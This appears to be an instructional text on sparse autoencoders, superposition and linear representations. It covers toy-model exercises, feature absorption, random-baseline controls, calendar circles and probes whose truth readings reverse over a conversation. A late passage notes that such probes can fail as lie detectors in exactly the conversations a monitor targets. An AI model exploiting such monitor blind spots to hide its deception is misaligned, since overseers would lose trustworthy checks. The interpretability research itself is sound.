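The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises total activation, and λ sets the balance between them. If the columns of D could be any length, the SAE could reduce the second term without changing the reconstruction by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D.

The penalty favours the true directions when features are active alone. If one feature of the pentagon is active with value 1, a latent along its direction can rebuild h with an activation of 1, while two latents, one 36 degrees to each side, would need activations totalling 1.24. As a side effect of the penalty, a latent active alone settles at λ/2 below the correct value.

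Some latents die during training. If a latent's reading is negative on every input, the ReLU outputs zero, the gradient is zero too, and the latent gets no signal to change. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, restarted dead latents in six steps:

1. At four points in training, find the latents that have not been active in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a large random sample of inputs.
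3. For each dead latent, pick one of these inputs, with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length 1 and use it as the latent's direction in D.
5. Point the latent's row of E the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live rows, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's stored averages for the changed weights.

A restarted latent therefore begins with the inputs the SAE reconstructs worst, which in the toy model often contain the missing feature. Its short row in E keeps it from disturbing the other latents at first. In ARENA's version of the exercise, restarts help every copy eventually find all five features.

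The method began with simulated data, when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested it on artificial features at the company Conjecture in 2022. Their code was proprietary, so *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* provides a public version. Bricken and colleagues then applied an SAE to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and closely examined 4,096 of the resulting latents. They preferred it to stronger methods partly because it could handle that much data and partly because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself could not access.

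### Measuring recovery, and a random control

The usual measure of success is the mean max cosine similarity. For each true direction, students find the latent direction with the highest cosine to it, then average over features:

score = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(W_i, D_j)

A score of 1 means that every feature has a latent pointing exactly its way. But a high score is easy to get in two dimensions, because a plane has so little room. Directions chosen at random, with no training, have these expected scores:

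| Random directions in a plane | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.98 with 20 latents is therefore not evidence that a student's autoencoder has recovered the features. Every class should run this control, ideally after students guess the result. A larger toy model makes a better test because 40 random directions score only about 0.65 against 40 features in ten dimensions.

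One latent can also count as the match for several features, and surplus latents don't affect the score. A stricter test requires each feature to have its own latent within a few degrees of it.

### Why success is expected here

According to arena-in-12-weeks, students should see the latent directions "snap toward the true feature directions". There is good reason to expect this, because the hidden vectors are sums of a few fixed directions with positive weights, as the SAE assumes. The student also knows how many features there are and can choose a suitable number of latents.

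The two-dimensional version is even easier. Because the features are rarely active together, a scatter plot of the hidden vectors shows five spokes, and a student could measure their directions by hand. This plot is worth making before training the SAE.

Even here, the SAE's latents can point in the right directions while their activations are slightly wrong. The encoder faces the same trade-off as the toy model's output step, where a bias that removes the false signals between features arranged in a pentagon also distorts the true signal.

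Finding a direction and reading a value are different achievements. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature, all of which students can test in the toy model:

| Level | Claim | Test in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The hidden vector carries some information about the feature | A decoder beats guessing the feature's average |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers its value to a stated accuracy | R² is high enough |
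| 3. Identification | The method finds the feature's direction | The direction matches a column of W |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the original | Feeding ĥ to the output step gives nearly the same outputs |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route | Removing one latent removes one output |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts effects it was not fitted to | It predicts the result of new interventions |

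Meeting one level doesn't imply meeting the levels below it. For example, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point in a plane exactly, which passes the test for level 4, but they can't match the five directions of a pentagon. A successful toy SAE is unusual because it provides evidence for level 3, and testing that level requires knowing the true features.

### Features that occur together

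A small change to the data can make the SAE learn different directions. Suppose the data has four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, with exactly one x and one y active on every input and their values drawn independently between 0 and 1. A toy model with two hidden dimensions stores the two x features in opposite directions and the two y features in opposite directions at right angles to them, as it does with any two anticorrelated pairs. SAEs trained on its hidden vectors almost always learn the four diagonals between these directions instead, so each latent represents a combination, such as x₁ with y₁.

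Latents along the original directions and latents along the diagonals can both rebuild every point, but the SAE learns the diagonals because their penalty is lower on average. If the arrows have length 1, the hidden vectors fill a square evenly. Latents along the original directions then need a total activation of x + y, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals need √2 times the larger of x and y, which averages 0.94.

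Arguably, the SAE hasn't failed here, because it receives only the hidden vectors, and four diagonal features could have produced the same square of points, so the data don't determine which features the experimenter chose. This defence is fair but slightly overstates the ambiguity. Positions are independent along the two original axes but not along the diagonals. A method that looked for independent values could therefore find the original axes, but the SAE's loss doesn't reward independence.

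Students can test the explanation by letting some inputs contain only one active feature. The original directions give a lower loss on those inputs and, by the same calculation, a lower loss overall once such inputs make up about 22% of the total.

A related problem arises when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces it with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 no longer responded whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

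The SAE reduces its total activation by using a single latent when both features are present. With both features at 1, separate latents need a total activation of 2, but one latent along their sum needs only 1.41. The encoder row for feature 0 subtracts feature 1, so feature 0's own latent stays off when both are present. The reconstruction is still perfect, so the change can't be detected from the loss.

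Researchers call this absorption, and it is worse than ordinary feature splitting. In splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad latent with narrower ones that still detect what they appear to detect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math" becoming "algebra" and "geometry". In absorption, a latent appears to detect a broad feature but has arbitrary exceptions. For instance, one latent in an SAE for the language model Gemma seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem.

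Forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same directions removed absorption in the four-feature toy model and in one with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions. This worked because the latent for feature 0 could no longer subtract feature 1 in the encoder without also subtracting it in the decoder. But the follow-up, *Broken Latents*, reports that the fix fails when the SAE has fewer latents than features, and that SAEs with this constraint still seemed to show absorption on Gemma 2 2B.

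One of ARENA's creators wrote in a comment on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* that toy models can have so much symmetry that tying the weights fixes many problems, and that ARENA includes the toy SAE mostly to illustrate concepts.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Recovery can also fail for reasons other than correlations. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most about eight active at once. In some runs, certain features could appear only with a "parent" feature. Full recovery required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

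None of the 200 main runs achieved this, including those with fully independent features. None of the 3,300 further runs with a faster training method did either, although a third of those had too few latents to succeed. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but a typical feature's best cosine similarity was 0.47 to 0.73 across the ten main settings. Random directions would give about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the features, but not nearly enough to identify them.

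Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. The fraction of latents active in the SAEs was 10 to 28 times the fraction of features active in the data, so at least 75 latents were active on a typical input, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With so many active latents, an SAE can rebuild the hidden vectors even if its latents don't match the features. Doubling the training time at one setting made almost no difference.

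For two features where one implies the other, theory predicts that the best solution merges them, much as in absorption. None of the runs met the paper's test for merging, so a result about the best solution may not describe what training finds. All the runs used the same set of feature directions and a basic SAE without restarts, so they don't show that better versions would fail too.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared four newer designs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active features, 20. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number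 of latents active on every input, whereas the others let that number vary.

TopK's success shows that the hidden vectors contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three designs failed for some other reason. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43% and the other designs' to 7–9%, with nearly all the recovered features among the most common. Every design still explained about 71% of the variance. Researchers studying a language model can't count the missing features, so they would see only the explained variance.

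A toy model with five features in a plane is therefore a poor guide to how well an SAE works at scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also judged earlier synthetic tests too small and unrealistic for comparing SAE designs. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, includes correlated features and features that depend on one another.

### Random baselines in language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they evaluate its SAE indirectly. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether these evaluations can distinguish a trained SAE from one that can't learn properly. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first version kept its latent directions at their random starting values, and the second let each direction turn only a little from its start. The third kept the encoder's weights fixed, which largely determine when each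 latent is active.

The restricted versions came close to the normal SAEs on all four evaluations:

| Evaluation | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions in words predict a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Predicting concepts is evidence for level 1 or 2 of the six levels, and editing behaviour is evidence for level 5. Variance explained is relevant to level 4, though a direct test would check whether the language model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place. None of the four is a test of level 3. A high score can therefore be useful evidence about monitoring or editing a model without showing that the SAE found the model's own features.

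The result doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. The gap in variance explained is larger than it looks, since the restricted versions leave 21% unexplained, compared with 15% for fully trained SAEs. The second version is also far from random, because its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values and so could turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

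Bricken and colleagues had earlier used a different control, a language model with randomised weights. In their automated test of how well descriptions predict activity, the latents from this model had a higher median score than those from the trained one, although human scoring favoured the trained model. Many of the randomised model's latents responded to a single word or word fragment, which is easy to describe. An SAE can thus find patterns that come from the text and not from anything the model learned.

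Students can run a small version of the restricted test by fixing 20 random directions in D, training only the encoder and biases, and comparing the result with a normal SAE. They should first predict which measurements will differ. With a small λ, the frozen SAE should reconstruct the hidden vectors nearly as well as the normal one, and its recovery score will be about 0.98 even though its directions never moved. If the normal SAE trains well, repeating the comparison with 40 features in ten dimensions should show a much larger gap in recovery than in reconstruction.

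### Recovering features from the weights

The toy model is also used to test methods that work on weights instead of activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits W into simple pieces that add up to it. A small network learns to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. During training, the method shrinks each piece by a random amount, which can be larger if the network predicts that the piece is unimportant, and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes the network to rate as few pieces as possible as important.

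The right answer is one piece per feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere. With five features in two dimensions, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 pieces. Five matched the columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The mean max cosine similarity was 1.000 in this model and in one with 40 features in ten dimensions. The recovered columns were within about 1% of their original lengths, whereas an earlier method of this kind made them about 10% too short.

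This is level 3 evidence about the weights, and the random cuts add some evidence for level 5. But the problem is easier than the SAE's. Each feature enters the toy model through its own input coordinate, so its direction is already a separate column of W, which a student can read off without any method. The experiment shows that this method reaches the sensible answer, but not that it could find features whose coordinates are unknown.

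In a second experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues tested for feature splitting by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, between the toy model's two steps. Methods that explain a layer through sparse latents can keep dividing such a step into finer pieces as the number of latents grows. In the two-dimensional model, the new method used only two pieces for the identity matrix, the minimum, and five for W. It could have used more, but extra pieces would not have let it remove more of the matrix on any input, because the network needs both dimensions almost all the time.

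## Whether language models store features as fixed linear directions

The toy model can't show whether language models store features as fixed linear directions, because it gives each feature one direction by construction. Elhage and colleagues expected such directions in real networks for other reasons. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can read a direction with a single weighted sum, so directions are a convenient format.

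That argument makes it likely, but not certain, that features are directions. *Features*, an online tutorial, rates this claim at "medium-high" confidence and warns that some features may be nonlinear or depend on context.

### Four claims in one

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a layer represents features as a weighted sum of vectors. Prieto and colleagues write it as

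h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

where x is an input such as a passage of text, ρ_j(x) is a number measuring some interpretable property of it, such as being in French, and w_j is a vector. The formula combines four claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The activation vector is a sum of separate contributions | One feature's contribution depends on the values of the others |
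| One-dimensional | Each contribution is a number times a vector | A feature's values trace a circle or a curve |
| Fixed | The vector is the same in every context | A direction tracks a property in one text and its opposite in another |
| Human | ρ_j is a property that people would name | A direction matches the named property only some of the time |

People who disagree about the hypothesis are often discussing different claims. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* distinguishes at least three things that researchers have studied under that name. In a comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the post's author calls linearity and interpretability logically independent. A network could use a format more complicated than directions in which every part still stands for something people understand, or it could have directions that mean nothing to anyone.

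### Signs of superposition in language models

Superposition is a separate question, and the evidence for it in language models is mostly indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how quickly the loss falls as a model gets wider. It starts with a ReLU output model of up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and uses weight decay to control superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, starting with the most common. Reversed weight decay pushed the length of each feature's vector towards 1, so the network stored nearly all the features.

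When there was little superposition, the loss came from the features that the network dropped, so how fast it fell depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps between directions. The average squared overlap among many directions in m dimensions is at least about 1/m, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

For language, the loss would fall at very different rates in these two cases. The frequency of a token (a word or word fragment) is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If a model with m dimensions stored only the m most common of 50,000 tokens, the total frequency of the rest would be roughly proportional to ln(50,000/m). Going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would then lower the loss by only 18%, whereas with strong superposition it would halve the loss.

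Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They modelled the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α, where m is the model's width, and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. With this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on model size. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, gave α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

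They also examined the matrix that each model uses to score possible next tokens, which has one direction per token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions have the same average squared overlap. A model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions must either give some tokens overlapping directions or leave some out, so the result mainly shows that it doesn't leave any out. Tokens are also not the features that interpretability researchers most want to find, such as whether a text is sarcastic.

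The fit to the losses is better evidence, but wider language models are usually deeper too, and the explanation works only if the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues didn't study why language models end up in strong superposition without the reversed weight decay. A causal test would change the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its size fixed, then measure the loss.

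Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a network, are another possible sign. In the toy model, an attacker who wants to change output i can make a small change to every input that interferes with it. For arrows of length 1, a change of total size δ can shift the output, before the ReLU, by up to δ/√D, where D is the feature's dimensionality. This maximum is δ for a feature with its own dimension and 1.58δ for one in a pentagon. The squared error is therefore proportional to 1/D, the number of features per dimension.

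When Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's size, the network's vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the network to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* links adversarial examples to superposition in toy models but is cautious about extending this to real networks, since there are good explanations that don't involve superposition. One of its predictions is that an attack on one model should fool others if correlations lead the models to arrange their features alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* compared class directions across toy models and found more similar arrangements when inputs were correlated.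 These results don't show how much superposition a language model has.

### Probes, steering and a board game

Researchers usually test for a linear direction with linear probes or steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier studies that found single directions for the truth of a statement and for quantities such as latitude, longitude and year of birth.

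A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. Steering gives evidence about use but little about how many dimensions the property occupies, since moving a point along one axis of a circle would also change behaviour.

Neel Nanda describes a more demanding test, based on the board game Othello, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Researchers had trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in randomly played games. A nonlinear probe could determine from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but linear probes couldn't. When the researchers edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. The network therefore seemed to use a representation of the board that was not linear.

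Olah suggested that the network might still be linear with respect to a different set of features, and Nanda found that it was. The network predicts moves for both players and stores each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can read these features, and editing the activations along the probe's directions makes the network play moves that are legal on the edited board.

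Anyone probing for "black" would see the direction reverse every turn, because a black piece is "mine" when Black is about to move and "theirs" when White is. The direction for "mine" stays the same. This result supports linear directions, since the prediction went against the evidence available at the time and could easily have failed.

It also shows how someone could defend the hypothesis against any failed probe by saying that researchers were looking for the wrong features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. This defence is convincing only if someone then finds the right features and shows, as Nanda did, that changing them changes the network's behaviour.

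### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known evidence against one-dimensional features comes from how models represent days, months and years. Engels and colleagues took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped latents that pointed in similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in the right order, and so did the months. The years of the twentieth century also formed a circle in order in GPT-2.

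They needed a definition of a truly two-dimensional feature, because any two unrelated features also span a plane. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that are never active together. They scored how close each of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 came to meeting these conditions, since real data rarely meet them exactly. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th hardest to split.

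Statistics of this kind can't settle the matter alone. When only one feature is active at a time, the toy model's pentagon also spreads points over a plane so that no straight line contains many more than a fifth of them, even though its five features are separate by construction. Telling the two cases apart requires finding out how the model uses the plane.

Engels and colleagues therefore gave the models questions such as which day is two days from Monday:

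| | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but is no better than chance, so the existence of a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the circle directly:

1. Take the activations at the word for the day, and keep the five directions along which they vary most.
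2. Fit a linear map from those five directions to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced.
3. Replace the day's position on the circle with the calculated position of another day.
4. Set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts, so that the model can't read the original day from there.

They ran 294 such experiments for days and 1,584 for months, and measured how far the model's scores shifted towards the answer for the substituted day or month. In early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the substituted day. The effect faded in later layers because by then the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt.

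They also moved the point to 2,100 positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if it uses the plane as a whole. When the text contained "very early" or "very late" on a given day, the point shifted towards the previous or next day. In a pentagon of separate features, a point between two arrows would mean that both features were active.

This is good evidence that Mistral uses a two-dimensional feature for these questions, but such features may be unusual. A comment on *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* reports that among about 2,000 groups of latents in Mistral, only the days and the months looked clearly interesting. Engels and colleagues couldn't tell whether multidimensional features are rare or their method misses most of them, for instance those with more than two dimensions. Word statistics alone can also arrange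 months in a circle, as in the Wikipedia model, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the plots.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity that is not naturally circular, the current length of a line of text. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to work out this length from tokens, because it doesn't receive visible characters. The paper traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

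The model stores the count on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. If each feature had one direction, the simplest scheme would be to store the count as a distance along a straight line, but a curve leaves more room between neighbouring values. For example, 80 evenly spaced points on a line from −1 to 1 are 0.025 apart, while 80 points around a circle of radius 1 are 0.079 apart.

The model adds up token lengths to find its place on the curve. Its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, twist the curve to estimate the distance to the line's limit. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which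 they compare to visual illusions.

So the model stores the count on a curve but uses a linear boundary to determine whether to break the line. A linear probe for "time to break the line" could succeed even though the count doesn't lie along any single direction.

### How much these cases count against directions

The objection dates back at least to the 2022 paper, which has an appendix on how features as directions fit with features as multidimensional surfaces. The paper's defenders can answer the new examples in two ways.

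One answer is to describe a curve as many overlapping directions, each covering a small range of values. A sparse autoencoder represents the character counts this way, with a family of latents that are active on successive parts of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The curve and the set of directions both fit the same activations, and the researchers recommend using the two descriptions together.

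This answer is weak because the number of directions is arbitrary. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has K latents evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Reconstructing a point on the circle halfway between two of them takes a total activation of 1/cos(π/K), which is 1.155 for six latents, 1.035 for twelve and 1.009 for 24. The sparsity penalty is therefore always slightly lower with more latents, so the number of latents reflects the size of the autoencoder, not the number of features in the model. A list of latents also omits their order around the circle, which a model needs to add two days to Monday.

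The other answer, which Engels and colleagues accept, is that "linear" only has to mean additive. Their circles lie in flat planes, and each plane's contribution adds to the rest of the activation vector. They propose a revised superposition hypothesis in which each feature has its own small subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others, instead of a single direction. An earlier version of their paper started a discussion about the difference between nonlinear and multidimensional features, which included a note by Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Most participants ended up treating additivity and one-dimensionality as separate claims.

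The additive claim could still be false, and Elhage and colleagues give an example of what that would look like. Two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 can share a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is 0.362. The first decimal digit stores x rounded down to one decimal place, and the remaining digits store y. No direction corresponds to y, because the same value of y gives a different t for each range of x.

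When features are always active, even a crude version with smoothed steps reconstructs the two numbers better than keeping one or storing their average. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless suspected that large models rarely use such schemes. Engels and colleagues cite a study in which recurrent networks, an older type of network, learned nonlinear representations of sequences. The calendar circles and the character counts are evidence against one-dimensionality but not against additivity, so they are not examples of this kind of nonlinearity.

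### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A direction could also change its meaning from one context to another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers and gave the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no". They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer to distinguish factual answers from false ones. The probe separated the two cleanly on new questions.

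Then they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, so it now classified false answers as factual. A probe for ethical answers behaved the same way. These probes might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day prompts included. The new probe had to pick out factual answers whether or not the prompt called for reversed ones.

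The new probe's readings still reversed in ordinary conversation. The researchers replayed a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious, and another in which a model describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. Readings for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

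| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The researchers included the more outlandish conversation partly because the facts about consciousness are open to dispute. The readings also reversed when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation instead of receiving a script it hadn't written. Science fiction stories with similar content had much less effect. The 12B model in the same family showed somewhat weaker changes than the 27B, and the 4B model showed few.

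The researchers fitted the probe for truth once and never moved it, so the direction stayed fixed while the positions of particular answers along it changed during the conversation. The same direction still separated true from false science answers in that conversation, which would be odd if the model had reversed its whole representation of truth.

The results fit better with a direction for something like "what the current speaker would assert". A character who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. When the researchers had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role play as an explanation.

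If that is right, the case resembles Othello. The direction would have kept its meaning, and "factual" would be the wrong name for it, as "black" was the wrong name for "mine". The evidence would then count mainly against the idea that directions match human concepts, and less against the idea that they are fixed. But nobody has found the stable feature here and tested it by intervention, as Nanda did with Othello. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations and haven't established how the change happens.

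The distinction hardly matters for anyone building a lie detector, because a probe that works on isolated questions can be wrong in the long, strange conversations where a monitor would be most useful. Steering has a similar problem, since in some of the experiments pushing the activations along the same direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because researchers usually assume that a latent means the same thing throughout a text.

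### A circular variable in the toy model

Students can meet these problems in the toy model by giving it a feature that isn't a single direction. The data come from one angle, such as the time of year, which is present with probability p. Twelve input coordinates each respond to a range of angles:

```
present = random() < p
angle   = 2π * random()
for k in 0..11:
    x[k] = present * max(cos(angle - 2π * k / 12), 0)
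```

When the angle is present, five or six neighbouring coordinates are nearly always active together. Before training a ReLU output model with two hidden dimensions, students should predict how many of the twelve coordinates it can reconstruct. Those who remember the pentagon may guess about five.

The model can reconstruct all twelve coordinates perfectly, however often the angle is present. The solution has twelve arrows at 30-degree intervals, each with length √(1/3), or about 0.58, and no bias. Suppose the angle points at coordinate 0, so that x₀ = 1. Coordinate 0 contributes 1/3 to its own output. The two neighbours 30 degrees away have the value 0.87 and contribute 1/4 each, and the two 60 degrees away have the value 0.5 and contribute 1/12 each, for a total of exactly 1. As a control, students can shuffle each coordinate separately across the examples, which removes the circle and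 makes perfect reconstruction impossible.

They can then switch on one coordinate alone, which never happens in the data. That coordinate's output is 1/3, its nearest neighbours' outputs are 0.29, and the next ones' are 0.17. The network responds to this input as it would to a faint version of the whole pattern for that angle. Moving the hidden vector around the circle changes the outputs together, and none of them can be turned on alone.

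Now the class can discuss what "the feature" is. There are at least three reasonable answers:

- There are twelve features, because the model has twelve input coordinates and the loss scores each one separately.
- There is one two-dimensional feature, because the network uses the whole plane and no rotation splits it into independent parts.
- There is one feature that takes values along a curve, because the experimenter generated everything from a single angle.

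Whether this network has superposition depends on how its features are counted. If each coordinate is a feature, twelve features share two dimensions, each with a dimensionality of 1/6, and they meet both parts of the definition by Prieto and colleagues. There is no superposition if the circle is a single two-dimensional feature, because it then has the two dimensions it needs and shares them with no other feature.

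To study how circles share hidden dimensions, students can add a second, independent angle with its own twelve coordinates. Four hidden dimensions are enough to give each circle its own plane, at right angles to the other. With three, the planes must share at least a line, so the circles interfere whenever both angles are present.
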